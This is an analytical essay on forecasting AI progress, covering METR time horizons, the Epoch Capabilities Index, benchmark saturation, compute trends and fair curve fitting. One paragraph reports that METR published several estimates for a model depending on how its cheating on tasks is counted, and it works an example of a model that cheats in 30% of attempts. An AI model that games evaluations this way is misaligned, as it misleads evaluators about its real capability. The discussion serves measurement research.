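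Long tasks are scarce because timing them takes a lot of skilled work. Three attempts at a 40-hour task take three weeks, and some attempts fail. METR therefore relies on estimated times for many of the longest tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

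An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, because it shifts the whole curve without changing its shape. An error that grows with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler suggests one he could not test: METR may have assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks. If so, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, which could hide an acceleration.

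Changes to the method can also change the shape of the curve. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fit that limits extreme parameter values. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), the correction reduced time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 320 to 293 minutes. With a doubling time of four months, a 20% reduction equals little more than five weeks of progress. But the correction lowered recent estimates more than early ones, and a test of acceleration is especially sensitive to that difference.

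Changing the task suite also changed the measured horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite to 3 hours 34 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a 56% increase for the same model. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. That is reassuring, but joining old values for early models to new values for late ones would have created a false acceleration in the series.

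Cheating adds uncertainty that confidence intervals don't cover. In June 2026 METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each using a different rule for counting cheating, and did not consider them robust. Suppose, for example, that a model honestly solves half of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, cheats in 30% and fails the rest. With b = 1, the horizon is 16 hours if cheating counts as failure, 40 hours if the analyst drops those runs, and 64 hours if cheating counts as success. A forecast therefore has to specify both the task suite and the rule for counting cheating.

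The scale itself is also a problem, because a tenfold increase in human time does not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how human time converts into difficulty for AI. The relation is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The frontier crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 and o1, so the gains since then are larger, relative to the earlier ones, when measured in difficulty for AI than when measured in human time.

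The mix of tasks in the suite can instead make steady improvement look like a speed-up. This happens when the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than the short tasks do, and frontier models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. A bend in the trend is therefore weak evidence of acceleration if it coincides with a change in the kind of task.

Finally, the horizon covers work with checkable results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's new suite includes tasks that call for judgment, such as designing an evaluation of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Using company data on real work, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous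 requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from models' ECI scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If these ratios stayed constant, both kinds of work would follow the same type of curve. Naam argues that the ratios are growing, in which case a result on METR's tasks would not apply to research inside the companies.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

ECI has no fixed ceiling, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as the old ones fill up. The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

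score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and a the sharpness with which the benchmark separates models. Epoch estimates all of these together, from whichever results are available, and then rescales C. With a = 1, the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% each count as one unit of capability before rescaling.

On this scale, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-6 Astra scores 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both and four other models on real work tasks at Epoch. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

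A forecaster can convert a time-horizon forecast into ECI points at five points per doubling, assuming this rule also holds for the 50% horizon. The worked example's exponential then gains 15 points a year, while its hyperbola gains about 17 points in the first year and 27 in the second. A hyperbola would therefore appear on ECI as an upward bend in a line that has been roughly straight, and it would still reach infinity on the same date.

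The size of an ECI point depends on the logistic formula. If real benchmarks respond to capability in some other way, the order of the models will barely change, but the distances between them will, and acceleration is measured from those distances. Designers also aim new benchmarks at whatever separates current models. A run of new tests in mathematics and coding can raise the scores of models that are strong in those fields and make general progress look faster. Because Epoch estimates everything together, new results also slightly revise old scores. The forecaster should save a dated copy of the whole table and compare models only within one edition.

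### Benchmarks with a ceiling

A score capped at 100% can never go to infinity. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). An exponential, a hyperbola and a logistic with a high enough ceiling could all have produced that rise, and all three predict a score of 100% from here on.

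The problem set also changed. The first score came from 50 problems and the last from a corrected set of 43, after Epoch found errors in many of the originals. The scores still clearly show that models improved enormously, but they can't be used to calculate how the growth rate changed.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, shows how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9% on the same puzzles with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

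The lower score leaves more than a third of the benchmark unsolved, while the higher one leaves no room for improvement. A series that switched from the lower-scoring harness to the higher-scoring one in September 2026 would show a sharp acceleration even if the model hadn't changed. A benchmark can still help if the forecaster keeps the harness fixed and uses only scores from the middle of the range, say 20% to 80%. But that usually leaves only a few scores over a few months, which is too short a period for the curves to diverge.

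### Running out of tasks or heading for infinity

The time horizon has no upper limit by definition, but any task suite has a longest task. As models approach that length, the fitted horizon can rise sharply for a reason unrelated to acceleration. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours, b is 1, and a model's success rate on them rises by ten percentage points each quarter. The fitted horizon is then 16 hours multiplied by the model's odds of success on those tasks.

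| Quarter | Success on 16-hour tasks | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 hours |
| 1 | 60% | 24 hours |
| 2 | 70% | 37 hours |
| 3 | 80% | 64 hours |
| 4 | 90% | 144 hours |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The success rate rises at a constant pace, but the horizon follows a hyperbola with q = 1, minus a constant 16 hours. The horizon becomes infinite when the success rate on the suite reaches 100%.

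Small samples make this worse. If the suite has 12 such tasks and METR runs each six times, five failures in the 72 runs give a horizon of 214 hours, one failure gives 1,136 hours, and none gives an infinite horizon. Regularisation keeps the published estimate finite, but the estimate then depends heavily on the strength of the regularisation. This is probably why the March 2026 correction mattered most for recent models. Faulty tasks can have the opposite effect. If a tenth of the 16-hour tasks are impossible, the success rate can't exceed 90% and the horizon appears to level off at 144 hours, however good the models become.

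A second suite has the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the suite's 37 benchmarks, up from 4 for GPT-5.5, and the sigmoid fit became less appropriate. The resulting time horizon estimate ranges from 8 minutes to an hour.

Longer tasks can separate the two explanations. In the table, a model that solves 90% of 16-hour tasks has a fitted horizon of 144 hours. If that horizon is right, the model should solve 69% of new 64-hour tasks, because the odds of success are 144/64. If it solves only 20% of them, the 50% point lies near 37 hours, and most of the apparent surge came from reaching the end of the suite. A forecaster can record the 69% prediction before anyone builds the new tasks. If a model's horizon really is close to infinite, its success rate should barely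 fall as the tasks get longer.

METR's November update is the first large check of this kind. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is indeed about a working week, longer tasks have again produced a finite estimate, which suggests that the spring estimate was an open-ended "at least 16 hours" because the suite's tasks were too short. Newsroom America likewise describes the updated trend as exponential.

The 80% horizon provides a check that requires no new tasks, because it reaches the ceiling of the existing suite later than the 50% horizon does. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Claude Mythos Preview comes close to exhausting METR's suite only at the 50% level. Its 80% horizon is about 4 hours, well within the suite's range. Real acceleration should raise both horizons by similar factors, but between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 the 50% horizon grew by a factor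 of about 2.5 and the 80% horizon by only about 1.4. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* interprets such a gap as a sign of noise in the recent 50% estimates, since the two horizons had previously moved together. The check isn't independent, however, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve.

Records of real work can provide a check independent of benchmarks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of the company's agents on its own research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are still far from 100%, so a ceiling would not hide an acceleration in the coming year. But they depend on OpenAI's own estimates of task length and success, and the mix of tasks changes as researchers learn what to delegate. To make the records usable for a test,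 OpenAI would have to re-run a fixed sample of old tasks with each new model.

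## What new evidence on compute can show

AI developers can increase compute as fast as someone is willing to pay for it. More compute produces more capable models whether or not AI contributes to its own development. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that progress in computer chess, computer Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration also required exponential increases in computing power. Better models are therefore not enough to show that AI is improving itself, just as better weather forecasts don't show that forecasting systems improve themselves.

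Rapid progress that comes with rapidly rising spending is therefore no evidence of self-reinforcing growth. Slower compute growth, in turn, need not refute a singularity forecast, because faster improvement in algorithms could make up for the missing chips. Compute figures are useful mainly because an analyst can subtract the purchased part of progress and examine what remains. (The subtraction isn't perfectly clean. If revenue from AI pays for the next generation of chips, the spending is itself part of a feedback loop, though one that has to run through factories and power stations.)

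### Splitting growth into compute and efficiency

Effective compute is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. The growth rates of the two factors add up in logarithms:

growth of ln(A·C) = growth of ln C + growth of ln A

Suppose training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x. Effective compute then grows 15x a year, and its log growth is 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71. If compute growth drops to 2.5x, effective compute grows 7.5x and its log growth is 2.01, about a quarter less.

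Turning this into a forecast of time horizons requires assuming that the horizon H is proportional to a power of effective compute, H = c·(A·C)^γ. The horizon's logarithmic growth rate then also falls by a quarter, which lengthens a doubling time of 4 months to about 5.4 months. The size of this slowdown doesn't depend on γ, but γ must be 0.77 for a 15x yearly increase in effective compute to produce the original 4-month doubling time.

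The same arithmetic gives the efficiency growth that a hyperbolic forecast requires. The hyperbola in the earlier worked example multiplies the time horizon by 10.4 in its first year and by about 40 in its second. If compute grows 5x each year and γ is 0.77, efficiency has to grow 4.2x in the first year and 24x in the second. If compute grows only 2.5x in the second year, efficiency has to grow 48x that year. A forecaster who believes in feedback from AI to AI research should publish these efficiency figures along with the curve.

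### How a compute slowdown would delay time horizons

The worked example held efficiency growth fixed at 3x. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that it would slow down too, because developers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In their model, efficiency grows according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

where E is experimental compute, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth of ln A settles at λ/β times the growth of ln E. If training and experimental compute grow together, both parts of the decomposition are proportional to compute growth, so halving it also halves the growth of the time horizon. In the worked example, log compute growth falls from 1.61 to 0.92 a year, and the 4-month doubling becomes 7 months instead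 of 5.4.

Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. At 80% success, the delay is 7 years. Longer and more reliable horizons are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows.

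These delays assume no singularity driven by software alone. Experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress in the model, so additional researchers, human or artificial, can't speed it up. When an appendix adds human researchers, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Neither version includes the growing workforce of AI researchers that a singularity forecast predicts.

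To check the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay nearly the same. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope fitted well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The slope is 0.454, so ten times the compute gives 2.8 times the horizon. The line flattens slightly at the high end. If the flattening is real, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from 2 years to 7.

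This slope doesn't fit recent progress. If effective compute grows 15x a year, the slope implies that time horizons double every 6.8 months, close to METR's long-run figure of 7. A 4-month doubling time would require effective compute to grow almost 100x a year. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 3 hours in August 2025. Doubling every 7 months from there gives about 6 hours in March 2026, when METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Either the slope is steeper for newer models or something besides total compute sped up progress.

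*METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 to reinforcement learning, which companies scaled up from a small share of their training compute. Such a shift can look like feedback for a few years. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 0.5% of training compute and grows 20x a year while the total grows 5x. Its share rises to 2%, 8% and 32% in three years, which leaves little room to keep growing faster than the total. The post expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason, but no slowdown is visible yet. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon really is about 40 hours, the horizon has kept doubling roughly every 4 months since Claude Opus 4.6, although the two models' figures come from different task suites.

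A real slowdown in compute growth would help show how much compute drives time horizons, which past growth alone can't establish because both have grown steadily for years. If compute growth halves and horizon growth falls by nearly half within a year or so, compute was driving most of the horizon growth. If time horizons keep growing at the same pace, efficiency must have started improving faster, as a feedback forecast requires. METR has already made one comparison of this kind. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

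### Kurzweil's double exponential on its own ground

Kurzweil's claim about computing per dollar predates the current AI boom, and enough time has passed to test it. His formula gives a doubling time for computing per dollar of 0.9 years by 2025. He repeats the formula in an appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), and derives from it the prediction that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023.

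The evidence for a double exponential looked good when he proposed it. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray also saw acceleration, with performance per dollar doubling every 7 years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. But Gray drew three separate curves, each with a constant growth rate, which makes the trend a series of exponentials with structural breaks between them rather than a double exponential.

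Two longer studies allow a direct test. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) tracks the cost of a standardised calculation from 1850 to 2006, and *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends the approach to 2022. Coyle and Hampton give growth rates as base-10 logarithms, so their 8.1% a year for graphics processors (GPUs) after 2015 means about 21% more computing per dollar each year. The table converts all rates to doubling times and adds Epoch AI's figure for recent AI chips. The last column gives the value of Kurzweil's formula at the middle of each period.

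| Period | Hardware | Measured doubling time (years) | Kurzweil's formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | Computers | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 3.7 | 1.0 |
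| 2023–2025 | AI chips (Epoch AI) | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Computing became cheaper at nearly the same rate in 2023–2025 as in 1945–1955, although according to the formula the rate should have more than doubled. The large acceleration came in one step during the 1940s, when electronic computers replaced mechanical calculators. Nordhaus's best estimate for the date of this break is 1944. His estimates for earlier machines have large errors, so the part of the record that most favours a steady speed-up is the least reliable.

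Conventional processors improved more slowly than GPUs. Until about 2004, chipmakers could double the number of transistors without increasing power consumption. When that stopped, clock speeds stalled, and between 2015 and 2022 the cost of computation on these processors fell by an average of only about 3% a year. *Green HPC* (2024) finds that the growth of the largest public supercomputers also slowed, with a clear break in the second half of 2013.

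The AI chip figure of 49% a year has a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, far below the formula's rate of about 116%. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Measurements that began in mid-2024 would therefore have shown progress nearly matching Kurzweil's curve. A longer comparison avoids this problem. Nvidia's GB300, which began shipping in 2025, is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016, while the formula gives a factor of about 770 for those nine years.

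The level of compute that $1,000 buys is also behind Kurzweil's forecast. At the end of 2025, the average $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10^15 bit-operations per second. This figure favors Kurzweil because it counts one 8-bit calculation as eight bit-operations and includes only the price of the chip. If the average grows 49% a year, it will reach the predicted 10^16 in late 2030.

The double exponential has failed for computing per dollar, because it requires the growth rate to rise with the logarithm of the level, as set out earlier. A defender could cite the jump in progress immediately after 1985, but that followed four decades of slowing. Another jump could come, but unless the doubling time then kept shrinking, it would be another structural break. The wider record is more consistent with constant rates. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020)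 reviews research that consistently finds long-run exponential improvement within individual technologies.

Total computing is another matter, because cheaper computing also attracts more spending, as Kurzweil noted in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*.

### The latest figures and what each forecast implies

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown 3.5x a year. Multiplying the growth in costs by the 1.49x yearly gain in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2x. On a log scale, higher spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute and better chips for one quarter. The split is approximate because the figures cover different periods.

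The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta plans to reach 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028. The capacity of the largest data centre would then have grown about 2.2x a year.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) reports that OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Capital spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, and the largest cloud companies were increasing theirs by about 70% a year.

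The next table shows what the three kinds of curve imply if a forecaster applies them to compute itself.

| Quantity | Levelling off | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier models | Yearly multiple falls below 4x and keeps falling | Stays near 5x | Rises above 6x and keeps rising |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | Yearly multiple falls towards 1x | Stays near 2.5x | Rises every year from 2.5x |
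| Largest data centre | Hyperion is late, or stays the largest for years | 3.7 million H100s in January 2028, 8 million in January 2029 | Well over 8 million in January 2029 |
| OpenAI's power capacity | Below 5.7 GW at the end of 2026, and further below trend in 2027 | 5.7 GW at the end of 2026, 17 GW at the end of 2027 | Above 17 GW at the end of 2027 |
| AI capital spending | Grows much less than 70% in 2027 | About $1.7 trillion in 2027 | More than that, with a higher percentage each year |

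None of these series is currently accelerating. Growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023, and OpenAI's internal forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 is below the company's own trend. For example, 12 gigawatts would mean growth of 2.5x a year, after two years of about 3x.

Several limits could soon slow compute growth further. One is the length of training runs, which has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about 9 months around 2027, after which longer runs would no longer make economic sense. If nothing replaces that source of growth, compute growth would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x, and the doubling time in the worked example would rise from 4 months to 4.6 months with efficiency growth unchanged. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but chip supply is also limited. In 2025 the bottlenecks were advanced packaging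 and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The leading companies have also been growing by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start at 20% and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x, so their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as total supply, and sustaining 4x growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $2 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

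Acceleration in compute would give some warning. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the very large sites that will operate in late 2028 have to be under construction by the end of 2026. If compute were growing hyperbolically, construction starts would have to accelerate first. Hyperbolic growth in capability would give no such warning if software drove it, because efficiency can improve without new data centres.

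### When developers publish no training compute

Developers have published no training-compute figures for the closed frontier models of 2026, and no independent estimates are available. In July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier and which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If training compute had kept growing 5x a year, a run of 2.5 × 10^27 operations should have taken place by then, but the public data can't confirm whether one did. Epoch AI has had only limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025, so the figure of 5x a year since 2020 does not measure what happened in 2026, even when it appears on a page updated in November.

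The size of a cluster limits how much compute a training run can use in a given time. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at peak. A 90-day run using all of Colossus 2 at 40% of peak speed would use about 4.7 × 10^27 operations. Extending the 5x trend from Grok 4 gives 4.3 × 10^27 by November 2026. Known hardware is therefore just large enough for the trend to have continued, but this does not show that it did.

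A company's total capacity is easier to estimate. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into about 1.7 million H100s, and a second estimate, based on a reported $16 billion of cloud spending in 2025, gave a broadly similar result. Spending alone can mislead because GPU prices change. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, but GPU rental prices rose by about 30% that year. At those prices, three times the money buys only 2.3 times as many GPU-hours.

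Total capacity also covers experiments and serving customers, and the final training run may use only a small part of it. If training takes a constant share, training compute grows at the same rate as total capacity, so a forecaster can use growth in total capacity to estimate it. But if the share falls from 10% to 5% while total capacity grows 4x, training compute only doubles. A forecaster who missed this would attribute too much progress to added compute and underestimate the gain in efficiency. Forecasts based on total capacity should therefore report results for a range of plausible training shares.

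## How to fit rival curves without favouring one

A comparison of growth curves is fair if the curves differ only in their formulas. Every curve needs the same data, the same definition of error and the same allowance for noise, and the forecaster should settle all of these before seeing which curve they help. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose which models count as the frontier.
2. Choose the scale on which to measure errors.
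3. Fit every curve by minimising the same error.
4. Carry the uncertainty of each measurement through to the fit.
5. Penalise curves for extra parameters.
6. For a hyperbola, trace how well every possible critical date fits, instead of reporting only the best one.

### Choosing the frontier

The usual rule includes a model in the fit if its time horizon was the highest measured up to its release. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) used METR's list of 15 such models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Only three came out before 2023, so any claim that growth was slower in the early years rests on those three. They are also hard to re-measure. METR (2026) did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on its newer task suite because that would have required significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

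The starting date can decide which curve fits best. In METR's original paper, Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 but noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. If it did, a logarithmic chart starting in 2019 would show a bend, while one starting in 2024 might show a straight line. It is safest to choose one starting date in advance and also report a fit from a second date.

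Including only record-setting models also favours lucky measurements. Suppose two equally good models come out together, and METR measures each with an error of about 30%. The higher reading, which enters the record, will be about 18% too high on average. If the errors are twice as large, the average excess is about 40%. Measurement errors have grown along with time horizons, so this bias inflates recent results more than early ones and can look like acceleration. One remedy is to select models on other grounds, such as taking each leading developer's flagship. That would still leave gaps, because METR doesn't measure every notable release. In summer 2026 its list lacked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

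### One error scale for every curve

Least-squares fitting finds the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. The errors can be differences in minutes or differences in logarithms, which are roughly percentage differences. The two measures can produce very different fits.

GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of 137 minutes on METR's original suite. On the raw scale, a curve that misses GPT-5 by 10% adds 13.7², or about 188, to the sum of squared errors. A curve that gives GPT-4 a horizon of zero adds only 4², or about 16, which is less than a tenth as much. On the logarithmic scale, a 10% miss adds the same amount for both models.

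In August 2025 an online post fitted the hyperbola H = C/(tc − t)^q to METR's data and found that it beat the exponential. A critic who checked the code discovered that the post had fitted the hyperbola to raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms. The post then scored both curves on raw horizons, which favoured the hyperbola because only its fit had minimised the error used for scoring.

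The critic refitted both curves on each scale, with q fixed at 2:

| Both curves fitted to | Error of hyperbola | Error of exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Raw horizons | 0.141, later given as 0.209 | 0.107 |
| Logarithms | about 6.9 | 1.29 |

The exponential fits better than the hyperbola on both the raw and logarithmic scales. The original post reversed this result because it compared the hyperbola's raw fit with the exponential's logarithmic fit. The critic published two different error values for the hyperbola's raw fit without explaining the discrepancy, but both are larger than the exponential's. The post's author accepted the correction and added a notice to the post.

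Logarithms are the better choice for time horizons because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. Epoch AI also uses them in its comparison of growth curves.

### A sigmoid fitted to raw horizons

Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to the 15 frontier models and placed its inflection point at 6 June 2025. Growth in minutes per month is fastest at that point, and then the curve begins to level off. METR's own sigmoid fit had put the inflection point far in the future.

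Since they minimised squared errors in raw horizons, the newest models largely determined the result. Their comparison of average squared errors has the same weakness. Taking square roots gives the typical miss in minutes:

| Curve | Fitted to | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Raw horizons | 5 |
| Product of two sigmoids | Success or failure on each task | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 18 |
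| Product of two splines (flexible curves) | Success or failure on each task | 23 |
| Product of two exponentials | Success or failure on each task | 54 |

Only the first curve was fitted to minimise the error that the table measures, so its better score is weak evidence about the shape of progress. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "is not fair", because the curves were fitted to minimise different errors and each was scored on the data used to fit it.

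The inflection date also implies a ceiling, because a logistic sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizon estimates for the models released on either side of that date, which are 92 minutes for o3 (16 April 2025) and 110 minutes for Grok 4 (9 July). A straight line between them gives a horizon of about 103 minutes on the inflection date, 6 June. Doubling that gives a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

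METR had already published an estimate above this ceiling on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. The estimate gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released days after the newest model in the fit, a horizon of about five hours. The best horizon grew by about 0.4 minutes a day between o3 and GPT-5, then by about 1.5 minutes a day between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Adding this model would have removed most of the evidence that growth was levelling off. The estimate was uncertain, though, and the lower end of its interval was below the ceiling.

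Later models gave stronger evidence against the ceiling. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, 3.5 times the ceiling, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This estimate comes from the newer suite, on which GPT-5's horizon was 56% longer than on the old one. Dividing the lower end by 1.56 gives 3.4 hours, right at the ceiling, so this model alone might not have ruled the ceiling out. But Claude Mythos Preview followed with at least 16 hours, and GPT-6 Astra now has about 40, almost 12 times the ceiling, if the report of a working week is right. Astral Codex Ten ranked the fit first in its "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame".

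This judgment of the curve is fair, but it is harsh on the paper, because Ge and colleagues write that they aim "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They call continued exponential growth plausible. The conference version, *Position*, has the same aim and also calls for more rigorous methods of evaluating AI forecasts.

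A fit to the early part of an S-curve can neither establish a nearby ceiling nor exclude one. A logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling is only about 10% below the exponential it started on, which is well within METR's measurement error, so the data alone couldn't exclude a plateau. METR says it doesn't fit a logistic because small differences in the early data can produce wildly different ceilings.

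Their stronger argument is about the cause of progress. They treat the time horizon as the product of two technologies, base models and reasoning, each following its own S-curve. A succession of such technologies can look exponential for years, then level off when no new one arrives. For k evenly spaced technologies, they derive approximately

H ∝ exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²)

where x is time and α the spacing between technologies. This holds between the first and last inflection points. The growth rate is the derivative of the logarithm, k − x/α, so it falls steadily and doubling times should lengthen. The doubling time has in fact shortened, to about 3.6 months in METR's November update, according to Faisal. Further breakthroughs could explain this, and Ge and colleagues say that such breakthroughs would sustain exponential growth.

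### Carrying measurement error through

A point on METR's chart is an estimate, and some estimates are much better than others. One simple way to account for this is to weight each model's squared logarithmic error by

w = 1/(m² + s²)

where m is the measurement error of that model's log horizon and s is how far models typically stray from the trend for other reasons. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to an m of about 0.64. If an older model has an m of 0.3 and s is 0.2, the older model gets a weight of 7.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 gets 2.2. The newer model then counts for less than a third as much. A raw-scale fit does the opposite and gives the most influence to the least certain measurements.

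The weights treat the errors as independent, but METR gives every model the same tasks, so the errors are correlated. If a few long tasks are easier than their human times suggest, all the strongest models look better. *How to game the METR plot* points out that with only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths, solving one or two more raises a model's horizon significantly.

A better method is to simulate the whole measurement many times. METR's suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks. In each round, the analyst draws families at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and re-estimates every model's horizon from those tasks. The analyst then selects the frontier models again and fits all the curves. If the hyperbola beats the exponential in 550 of 1,000 rounds, the data barely distinguish them. If it wins 990 times, the result doesn't depend on a few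 tasks. (That share measures how robust the result is. It isn't the probability that growth is hyperbolic.)

Each round should also vary the human task times. According to Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data, experts supplied these times for 29% of the tasks. The formula that turns successes into horizons needs checking too. METR's main method lets the steepness of the success curve differ between models. In Nguyen and Fithian's comparison, using one steepness for all models improved predictions on 11 of the 12 measures. Neither method uses release dates, so neither builds an exponential trend into the data. Still, a result that appears under only one of them is fragile.

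METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, so the fit should score each curve by the probability it gives to a measurement above 16 hours. If a curve predicts 8 hours with a typical error of a factor of 2, that probability is about 16%. If it predicts 32 hours with the same error, the probability is about 84%. Entering the horizon as exactly 16 hours would make progress look slower than it was, and leaving the model out would discard information.

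### Penalising extra parameters

An exponential has two adjustable parameters, a starting level and a growth rate. A hyperbola has three, C, tc and q, and it includes the exponential as a limiting case. If g is the growth rate at time zero, the hyperbola can be written as

H = H0·(1 − g·t/q)^(−q), with tc = q/g

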